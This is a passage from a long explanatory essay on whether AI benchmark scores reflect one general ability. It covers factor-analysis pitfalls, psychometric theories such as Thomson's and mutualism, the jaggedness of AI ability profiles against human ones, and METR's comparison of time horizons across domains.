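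Saturated tests also distort results by making the general factor look weaker. The small differences that remain between models are largely luck, which lowers the correlations between tests. Krakauer's four-benchmark battery is vulnerable to this because the best MMLU scores appear to level off at about 94%.

Changes in difficulty can also make abilities seem to merge. Sha and Zhao studied 134 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. As the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, the effective number of dimensions fell by 28%. But this decline disappeared when they used only the 70 problems on which the spread of results stayed about the same, so at least part of the decline came from problems becoming easy for most agents.

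*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the statistical model behind Epoch AI's index (the ECI), acknowledges that the results also depend on which benchmarks are included.

### Missing scores

Most large tables of AI benchmark scores are missing more than half their entries. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes one with 83 models and 49 benchmarks in which only 33.8% of the scores are present. If the gaps were random, only nine or ten models would have scores on both benchmarks in a typical pair (83 × 0.338²).

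Correlations based on only a few models are unreliable, and searching for the highest ones makes the problem worse. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a median absolute correlation of 0.97 between each of 132 benchmarks and its best single predictor. Some of the high correlations between unrelated kinds of benchmark reflect which models happened to have scores, according to the paper. One of its predictions is based on only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.88 in either direction, so a search through 131 unrelated benchmarks would find six or seven such correlations by chance, on average.

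Estimating missing scores can also inflate correlations. Suppose two benchmarks truly correlate at 0.6, and half the scores on the second are missing at random. Replacing each missing score with the best prediction from the first benchmark raises the correlation in the completed table to about 0.73, because the predictions lie exactly on a straight line, without the scatter of real scores. Epoch AI's component analysis used estimated scores, while Zhu's and Krakauer's main results used only models with complete scores. Since Epoch found the smallest first component of the three, estimated scores are unlikely to be the main reason for large general factors.

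### Copies counted as separate models

A factor analysis treats each model as an independent subject, like a person in a psychology study, but most models aren't independent. *PhyloLM* (2024) notes that a few hundred new language models appeared on Hugging Face every day, and that most new models are not built from scratch. Many are fine-tuned copies of existing models, given some extra training. Others are merges, which combine several models, or quantized versions, which store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

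Suppose a psychologist tests 4,000 people, then learns that they are 100 groups of 40 near-identical siblings. If scores within a group correlate at 0.8, a standard formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample size of 4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.8), or about 124. The results would look far more precise than they are. If the groups differed in size, the results would also mostly describe the largest ones.

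The simplest remedy is to remove the copies. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 114 models, no two of which have patterns of right and wrong answers that correlate at 0.8 or more. Removing copies doesn't necessarily weaken the general factor. In Zhu's data, before adjusting for date, the first factor's share was larger when each underlying model was counted only once.

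In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) kept the copies and tried to model their effects instead. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using answers to individual questions as well as total scores. They compared six structures, including a single general ability, six unrelated abilities (one for each benchmark), and a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general ability and a separate ability specific to its benchmark.

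Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model, which explained the relationships between benchmarks well without being too flexible. It predicted held-out answers only slightly better, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a model with a single general ability and 0.22 for one with six unrelated abilities. The model with six unrelated abilities can't explain why the benchmarks correlate, and it fitted the relationships between them worst.

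The specific abilities are harder to interpret than the general one. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fit well. Questions from different benchmarks evidently share features that neither the general ability nor the benchmark names capture.

Differences between benchmarks, mainly in difficulty, accounted for an estimated 43% of the variation in scores. The contributor, meaning whoever submitted the model, accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture (4%) or the type of tuning and deployment (2%). The contributor category also reflects unrecorded choices about data and training, so this doesn't mean that contributors themselves caused 9% of the differences.

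After adjusting for contributors and types of training, Hardy and colleagues found that general ability still rose consistently with model size. This is good evidence that copies and submission habits don't create the whole factor, but they do affect which models rank highest. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of them were still in the top 10%.

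The study may also help explain the negative correlations among the 188 well-known models. Models with only basic pretraining tended to be stronger in the ability specific to MuSR and weaker in the abilities specific to MATH and instruction following. If most models in a sample have similar general ability but different training, these differences in specific abilities can outweigh what the benchmarks have in common and make some correlations negative.

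There are three reasons to be careful with the size of this general factor. Bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in human data, and nobody has established whether they do the same for AI. The comparison of the six structures didn't correct for copies, though the later steps did. As Hardy and colleagues point out, the models people submit to one public leaderboard don't represent all language models.

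### Swapping the tests

A general factor depends heavily on which tests are used and who takes them. Suppose we gave today's leading models a traditional human intelligence test that asked them to define words, repeat digits backwards, do mental arithmetic and arrange coloured blocks to match a picture. Nearly every model would get full marks on the first three tasks, and without a robot body, every model would get zero on the blocks. Scores on each task would vary little or not at all, so the tasks could contribute almost nothing to a general factor, although they reveal a strong one in people.

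The ADeLe Team, which builds ability profiles of AI models, points out that a factor can disappear between generations of models, because an ability that distinguishes one year's models may be universal among the next year's. The structure of human abilities is fairly stable by comparison.

If people took the AI benchmarks, most would score close to zero on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and would have to guess on GPQA Diamond. The exceptions would mainly be mathematicians, programmers and scientists, each doing well in their own field. Among the general public, the scores would probably still correlate, because education helps with all three. Among people with doctorates, they might correlate weakly or even negatively, because someone who spends years on algebraic geometry has less time to learn software engineering.

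If the people and the models all took both sets of tests and their scores were pooled, the models would beat most people at definitions and graduate-level science, and the people would beat all the models at arranging blocks. Block arranging would then correlate negatively with the other tests, even if it correlated positively with them among people. There would be no positive manifold (a pattern in which all the tests correlate positively with each other), and the largest factor would probably separate humans from machines.

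## Is there one underlying ability, or many that are improved together?

A general factor describes how scores correlate but doesn't explain why. If someone reads several cheap thermometers in many places, the readings will correlate, and factor analysis will find a single factor, temperature, which causes them all. Economic figures such as sales and employment also tend to rise and fall together, but an index that summarises them doesn't cause any of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses this contrast to separate two views of the general factor in human intelligence.

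The general factor in AI benchmarks may reflect one underlying ability, so that improving it raises every score, or it may be a summary like an economic index, which developers can raise only by raising individual scores. Psychologists have argued about the same question in humans for more than a century, and they have found several ways a general factor can arise without a general ability.

### Thomson's dice

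Spearman thought of general ability as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size instead, but none of these is generally accepted as the one cause.

If one general factor produces all the correlations between test scores, a test with a loading of 0.9 on that factor will correlate 1.5 times as strongly with any third test as a test with a loading of 0.6 does. Spearman found roughly constant ratios like this in real scores and took them as proof of a general factor.

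Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the same pattern can arise without one. For a small example, suppose that memory, vocabulary and arithmetic are completely unrelated skills that vary equally between people. One test score is the sum of memory and vocabulary, another is the sum of vocabulary and arithmetic, and the last is the sum of arithmetic and memory. Thomson's formula for the correlation between two tests is

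correlation = shared skills / √(skills in one test × skills in the other)

Each of the three tests depends on two skills, and each pair of tests shares one, so the correlation between any two tests is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5, which is about the average in human test batteries. Factor analysis would produce a general factor that accounts for half the variance, even though no skill affects all three tests.

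Thomson used dice to make a larger version, with ten tests and 36 imaginary schoolboys. Each boy's scores came from 145 dice, and each die stood for one small ability. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. The scores still passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson concluded that the correlations left open whether general ability was real.

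*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) repeats the exercise on a computer with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. Only three of the abilities affected every test. Even so, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance (the average over a thousand reruns was 29%), and the scores passed a standard statistical test for a single factor. Real intelligence tests usually fail that statistical test, so the simulated scores, if anything, fit a single factor better than real ones do.

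Under this explanation, if each test uses a random fraction of a common pool of abilities, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their fractions. To match the average correlation of 0.79 between AI benchmarks in Zhu's data, each benchmark would have to use about 79% of the pool. About 6% of the abilities (0.79¹²) would then affect all twelve benchmarks.

With so much overlap, the pool starts to look like a general ability. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes this objection to Thomson's theory even for humans, arguing that abilities which can help with any task are just general ability divided into parts. The objection is stronger for AI, where the correlations are higher. But the parts would still matter to a developer. In the three-skill example, better memory would raise only two of the three test scores, whereas a rise in a single general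 ability would raise them all.

We can't choose between the theories from test scores alone. *Measuring mental capacity* finds that modern versions of Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable, so critics of Thomson have looked at the content of the tests. For example, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need nearly the same skills, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly.

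### Abilities that help each other grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other grow. It compares the mind to a lake, where cleaner water, more plants and more fish may occur together because each helps the others, without a single "lake quality" causing all three. Similarly, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which make memory more efficient.

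In their model, each ability has its own limit, set by biology and environment, and the limits can be completely uncorrelated. The abilities grow until each one settles at

level = own limit + help from the other abilities

where the help from another ability is its level times a coefficient. Suppose there are only two abilities, with limits K₁ and K₂ and a coefficient of 0.5 in both directions. Solving the two equations gives (K₁ + 0.5K₂)/0.75 for the first ability and (K₂ + 0.5K₁)/0.75 for the second. Both now depend on both limits. If the limits vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

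The coefficients can be much smaller when there are many abilities. With twelve, a coefficient of only 0.07 between each pair produces correlations of about 0.63. Van der Maas and colleagues also proved that when all the coefficients are equal, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway introduced in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea but specifies some of the small abilities. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single mental process is necessary for every test question, but that some attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, are necessary so often that they act as bottlenecks. Strength elsewhere can't make up for a failure in one of them. If someone has a 60%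 chance of keeping the goal in mind and a 50% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle, their chance of solving it is 30%. AI agents could have similar bottlenecks. An agent that loses track of its instructions will fail at long programming and office tasks, however much it knows about either.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a general factor in AI benchmarks. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of it because customers want models that are good at many things.

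The history of AI has examples that resemble each possibility. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The general factor in Spearman's equation is the underlying ability in the deep world, but it can be the total effort behind a model in the contingent world. A company with more money, or an extra year, can improve its model separately in maths, law and programming, and the new model will beat older ones at all three. Factor analysis can't distinguish the two worlds because it uses only the scores.

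The two possibilities would produce different results if developers often worked on one ability and left the rest alone. Epoch AI sees a hint of this in its "Claudiness" component, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and the Claude models of 2024 and 2025 didn't become exceptional at advanced maths. But Epoch doesn't treat this as strong evidence.

### Model size as a common cause

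Developers of open-weight models usually publish the models' sizes, so researchers can check how much of the general factor size explains. Kearns did this with 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks from BBH. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks had in common. Model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

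Kearns then repeated the analysis, this time assuming that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, and allowing model size to influence the factors directly. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is a proxy for model size rests largely on this result.

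The results don't support that conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without including model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. So the dominant factor split mainly because of the change of curve, though including size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity. The new factors can correlate with one another, and all three rise with model size, so they may still share a general factor.

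Kearns's simpler check, which subtracts the effect of size from the score on each task, is more informative. It weakened the correlations between tasks but lowered the largest eigenvalue by only a fifth, so size explains part of the general factor but leaves most of it unexplained. Results from other data are similar. According to Kearns, size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of size had a correlation of 0.70 with the largest factor, and so explained 49% of its variance. These figures may understate the effect of scale, since parameter counts don't include the amount of training data.

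This evidence fits the deep world somewhat better than the contingent one, because larger models improve at many tasks without developers having to work on each one separately. However, size doesn't help equally with everything. In Kearns's data, it explained 52% of the variance on a wordplay task but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. *g, a Statistical Myth* applies the same kind of analysis to ten attributes of cars and finds that the largest factor is essentially the car's size, which goes with a higher price, more power and more seats, but also worse fuel economy. So a factor can have a real common cause that improves most things without improving everything.

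### Does training in one domain improve the others?

A direct test would be to train a model further in mathematics only and compare its scores in law, programming and vision before and after, because the competing explanations predict different results.

| Source of the general factor | Effect of training only in maths |
|---|---|
| One ability (deep world) | If the training raises that ability, every score rises |
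| Overlapping small skills (Thomson) | Scores rise on benchmarks that need the same skills |
| Abilities that help each other (mutualism) | Maths rises most, and other abilities rise a little |
| Shared bottlenecks (process overlap) | Other scores rise if the training also improves a bottleneck |
| Separate abilities (contingent world) | Only maths scores rise |

Much recent work on training models uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, including simulated work environments for particular industries. If reinforcement learning in maths and programming made models much better at everything else, buying an environment for accountancy would seem wasteful. Epoch therefore considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than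 Claudiness is.

But spending is indirect evidence, and Epoch acknowledges that reinforcement learning might transfer very well between domains. Suppose a million dollars of legal training raises a model's law score by 10 points, and the same money spent on maths training raises it by 4. A developer who wants a better legal model will buy the legal training, even though the transfer from maths is substantial. The spending shows only that direct training improves a domain more than transfer does for the same money, which could be true in almost any world except a purely deep one.

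Epoch suggests another test, checking whether scores on a benchmark of some unusual skill follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect. The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted are close to what Epoch suggests. The results were mixed, and the picture puzzles were the main exception to the general factor.

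### What each answer means for a growth rate

If there is one underlying ability, a rise in the index is a reason to expect gains on untested tasks, at least those that depend on that ability. A forecaster could then apply a rate of 14 ECI points a year to work that has no benchmark yet.

In a contingent world, the same rate would mostly reflect where developers put their effort. The index would rise just as fast, but an untested task would improve only if someone had worked on it. Epoch AI points out that developers would have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. It still expects broad progress, as long as AI companies keep growing and can afford the work. Forecasting the index would therefore depend heavily on forecasting investment.

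Many possibilities lie between these two extremes, and the mutualism model can illustrate them. Suppose there are twelve abilities, with a coefficient of 0.07 between each pair. If developers train only one, each of the others eventually rises 23% as much as the trained one, which would look like weak transfer. But if developers train eleven at once, the twelfth rises 77% as much as those eleven (11 × 0.07) without being trained, because each of them contributes to its growth.

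The real coefficients are unknown, and some abilities may get no help at all. Still, the example shows that weak transfer in a single-domain experiment is compatible with large gains on untested tasks when developers improve many abilities together. It also shows that those gains depend on how widely developers spread their effort. If they trained only three of the twelve abilities, the other nine would rise 48% as much as the trained ones. An index of benchmarks for those three would not show the difference.

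## How uneven are AI abilities compared with human ones?

An AI model has a jagged profile if it is strong in some domains and weak in others. People who call AI jagged may mean that models differ from one another, with one leading in maths and another in software, for example. They may also mean that all models share strengths and weaknesses that people don't have. Either claim can be true without the other, and only the first conflicts with ranking models on a single index.

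### A shared shape

In this invented example, the scores are percentages.

| | Law | Maths | Counting objects in photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Model B | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Typical adult | 35 | 30 | 98 |

The models rank in the same order on every test, and their scores on any two tests correlate at exactly 1, so one factor accounts for all the differences between them. If an index puts A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, a model's index value determines its three scores exactly.

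No single position on this index fits the adult. The adult's law score corresponds to 0.25, a little above Model A, the maths score to 0.5, and the counting score to 8.8, far above Model C.

A factor analysis of the models alone would not show that all three are bad at counting, because it rescales the scores. So the large general factors in AI benchmarks don't rule out a profile of abilities very unlike the human one.

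People also differ in their strengths, perhaps more than models do, since human test scores usually correlate less strongly with one another than AI benchmark scores do. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, human scores and AI scores can each be summarised fairly well by one number, but the same number may not summarise both.

### The jagged frontier

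*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) credits the term "jagged frontier" to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. Dell'Acqua's team tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work more highly.

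Other consultants got a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. Answering it correctly required combining a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. The consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and can't do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of it.

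The experiment showed that misjudging this boundary can do harm. It didn't measure how uneven GPT-4's abilities were overall, because the researchers chose the tasks to fall on either side of the boundary.

### Ten human abilities

Measuring a whole profile requires choosing which abilities to include. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and divides those into many narrow ones.

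Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
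| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
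| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two of the ten abilities and zero in another. Its scores across all ten correlate with GPT-4's at about 0.6, so the two models tend to be strong and weak in the same abilities. This is some evidence that AI models share a common profile, but it comes from only two models by the same company.

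Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because they stop learning once training ends. Developers partly compensate by giving a model long documents or records of earlier work to read each time it is used. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

The low score for vision has more than one possible cause. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they were given the patterns in words instead of as an image. This suggests that the models could often work out the rule but had trouble seeing the pattern. It may also help explain why scores on the image version of these puzzles barely correlated with the general factor in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues.

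### What do later models score?

There is no official answer, because Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website in August 2026. In October 2025, Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased this confidence, but gave no new scores.

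Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are compared with human ones. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for GPT-6 Astra of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on a benchmark called AutomationBench. Most people would score close to zero on that tier of FrontierMath, but without a human score on AutomationBench too, the two percentages don't show where the model is weak by human standards.

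The framework would also hide much of the progress since 2025. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so Astra can't score any higher, even though it solves problems far beyond GPT-5. The cap makes sense for measuring how far a model is from a well-educated adult. But a growth rate calculated from the total would fall as models reached the cap in one ability after another, even if they kept improving just as fast.

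### Objections to the ten-ability score

Several works criticise how the score combines abilities. One of them, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), accepts that the underlying theory is well established, but objects that Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities and how to add them up.

These choices greatly affect the score. GPT-5 scores 90% if we count only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 28% if we count only speed and the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

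Researchers also choose which abilities to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. Using the scores for the closest abilities in the table above (10, 7, 4 and 10) and a zero for sensorimotor ability, GPT-5 would get about 39% instead of 57%.

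Another objection is that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the plain average for hiding imbalances and proposes a measure that accounts for them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a model with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

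But a stricter formula can hide progress. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%.

Psychologists found the ten abilities on this list by studying how people differ, and machines needn't differ in the same ways. So although the ten scores are useful for describing which human abilities a model lacks, they are weaker evidence about how many separate abilities the model has.

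### An index with four abilities instead of one

In 2026, a group of researchers tried to put people and models on the same scale by extending the ECI. They treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional models. A single scale didn't work well because average adults get nearly everything right on some visual puzzles but would have to guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

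The researchers therefore gave every model and group four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much it depends on each ability, and its own difficulty:

expected score = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × S(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guessing rate is the score random answers would get, such as 25% on questions with four options. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best estimate.

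Only 6% of the possible scores existed, or about six for each model or group. Many sets of abilities and weights fitted these scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of four abilities.

The researchers resolved this by requiring experts to be at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything and assuming that each new model in a family was probably better than the previous one. All the runs then produced the same four axes, which the researchers named after the benchmarks most closely tied to them.

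| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software), Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | About level with skilled non-experts |
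| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but recent models haven't taken the tests |

The researchers estimated how well the four-axis model and a one-axis version would predict unseen scores by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities each gave to the real scores. The total was about 1,000 higher for four axes, with a standard error of 33, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. A three-axis version achieved roughly four fifths of that improvement.

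Some of the improvement from one dimension to four must come from no longer having to fit people and models on the same line. The comparison doesn't separate this from improvement due to differences among the models, so it doesn't show that models alone need four dimensions.

The contrast with people is clearest on the scientific axis. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people trained in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts in each question's field scored 81%, and the best model scored 95%. The researchers caution that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. A model can learn both chemistry and biology, while a chemist has no reason to memorise biology.

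The positions on the other axes are less certain. In four of the ten runs, the best models were still below the average adult on fluid intelligence. Some of the human scores also come from very few people. For one set of hard maths problems, the skilled non-expert score came from one computer science student who didn't especially like maths, and the expert score came from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

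### What do people still find easier?

Examples of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them, but when the benchmark launched, every leading model tested scored below 1%, according to R&D World.

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. In a run with the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The four-axis analysis predates Astra's release, so the human lead on fluid intelligence may already be smaller than that analysis found.

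Simple visual tasks are a better current example. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about images that people can answer easily. Even with three attempts at each question, the best of eight models got only 65.6% right. On counting questions, the best score was 27.5%.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports more favourable results. Its 544 text and image questions include counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them and naming the colours of letters in a neon sign. The top five models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, but 73% of the errors across all models came from visual perception.

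Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in reliability, so they put the questions in groups of four similar ones and measured how often a model succeeded consistently within a group. The top five models averaged only 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. The exam is therefore good evidence that strong models still make elementary mistakes, but it can't show how common those mistakes are in everyday use.

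Everyday office work may be another weak point. The news article *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026) describes ShellBench, which gives AI agents short requests and a cluttered collection of emails, receipts, spreadsheets and outdated files. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks. In one group of tasks, agents recommended paying a duplicate or incorrect invoice 40.3% of the time. A careful person would probably do better, but the article gives no human score.

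### Uneven compared with what?

One reply is that a profile is jagged only relative to a chosen standard. In the invented table, Model C scores twice as high as the adult in law and maths, but less than a third as high in counting. If we take Model C as the standard instead, the adult is the uneven one, scoring half as high in law and maths and more than three times as high in counting. People also look uneven beside a pocket calculator, which is much better at arithmetic but can't do anything else, or beside a bat, which can find its way in the dark by listening to echoes.

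Human abilities seem balanced partly because of how we measure them. Intelligence tests usually set the average score on each part to the same number, so the average person scores equally on every part by definition. The ten-ability framework likewise uses the well-educated adult as the standard for full marks in every domain.

The reply correctly describes jaggedness as a relation between two ability profiles. But the human profile is still a useful standard, because employers have designed most jobs around what people can do. If an AI assistant can draft a contract but can't reliably read a scanned receipt, someone else has to read the receipts.

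A growth rate that only compares models with earlier models doesn't need a human standard, but a forecast of when AI will reach "human level" does, and the forecast date depends on the ability. The four-axis researchers estimated that models had already passed experts in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and would match them in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. Some of their dates differed by months or even years between runs of the same calculation.

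## Do mathematics, coding and other abilities improve at the same speed?

Suppose the best AI model scores 60 points in maths, 40 in law and 10 in counting objects. In parallel growth, each score rises by 10 points a year, so the profile stays jagged but "10 points a year" is true of every ability. In diverging growth, maths might gain 18 points a year, law 9 and counting 3, which changes the shape of the profile. An index that averages the three would still rise by 10 points a year, but that figure would be nearly right only for law.

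A single growth rate can therefore be meaningful when abilities differ greatly in level, as long as they don't improve at very different speeds. Abilities can share a general factor and still improve at different speeds. In the second case, all three scores correlate perfectly because they rise steadily, although maths improves six times as fast as counting. To find out whether domains improve at the same speed, researchers have to measure each one separately, in comparable units.

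### METR's comparison across domains

The time a task takes people could serve as a common unit for comparing abilities. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures the time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that a model completes 50% of the time, on nine existing benchmarks and METR's own software tasks.

| Domain | Tests | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
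|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (about 4 on METR's tasks) |
| Competition maths | MATH, Mock AIME | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (about 3 on Mock AIME) |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
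| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | – | About 20 months |

Computer use is the clearest case of parallel growth. Its horizons were about 50 times shorter than those in software and maths, but they were growing about as fast, roughly two years behind. At one doubling every four months, a horizon grows 64-fold in two years, which is close to the 50-fold gap. Part of the gap may have come from poor mouse control. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled.

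"Parallel" here means the ratio between the horizons stays the same. If one domain's horizon grows from 100 to 800 minutes in a year and another's from 2 to 16, both grow eightfold, but so does the gap between them in minutes.

Driving is the clearest example of an ability improving at a different speed. A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows about 1.5-fold in a year, compared with eightfold for one that doubles every four months. METR calculated the driving horizons from how far Tesla cars travel before a human takes over. Drivers may use the software mainly in conditions they know it can handle, and METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead. The figure therefore describes Tesla's product better than the frontier of self-driving. An index of language models wouldn't include this software anyway.

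Some domains have no doubling time in this unit, because longer tasks aren't harder and so there is no length at which a model starts to fail. On video benchmarks, models do almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones. When METR ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 3,000 such questions, its success rate barely changed with the length of the relevant footage.

Even where time horizons are a suitable measure, differences between doubling times in the range of 2 to 6 months may only reflect errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated from job-interview practice that people need about 8 minutes for easy problems and 40 for hard ones. If models go from solving half the easy problems to solving half the hard ones in a year, their horizon has grown fivefold, doubling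 every 5.2 months. If the hard problems really take people 80 minutes, the same results mean that the horizon has grown tenfold, doubling every 3.6 months.

### More recent estimates

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026, still cites the 2025 comparison for other domains. Other researchers have estimated time horizons in single domains.

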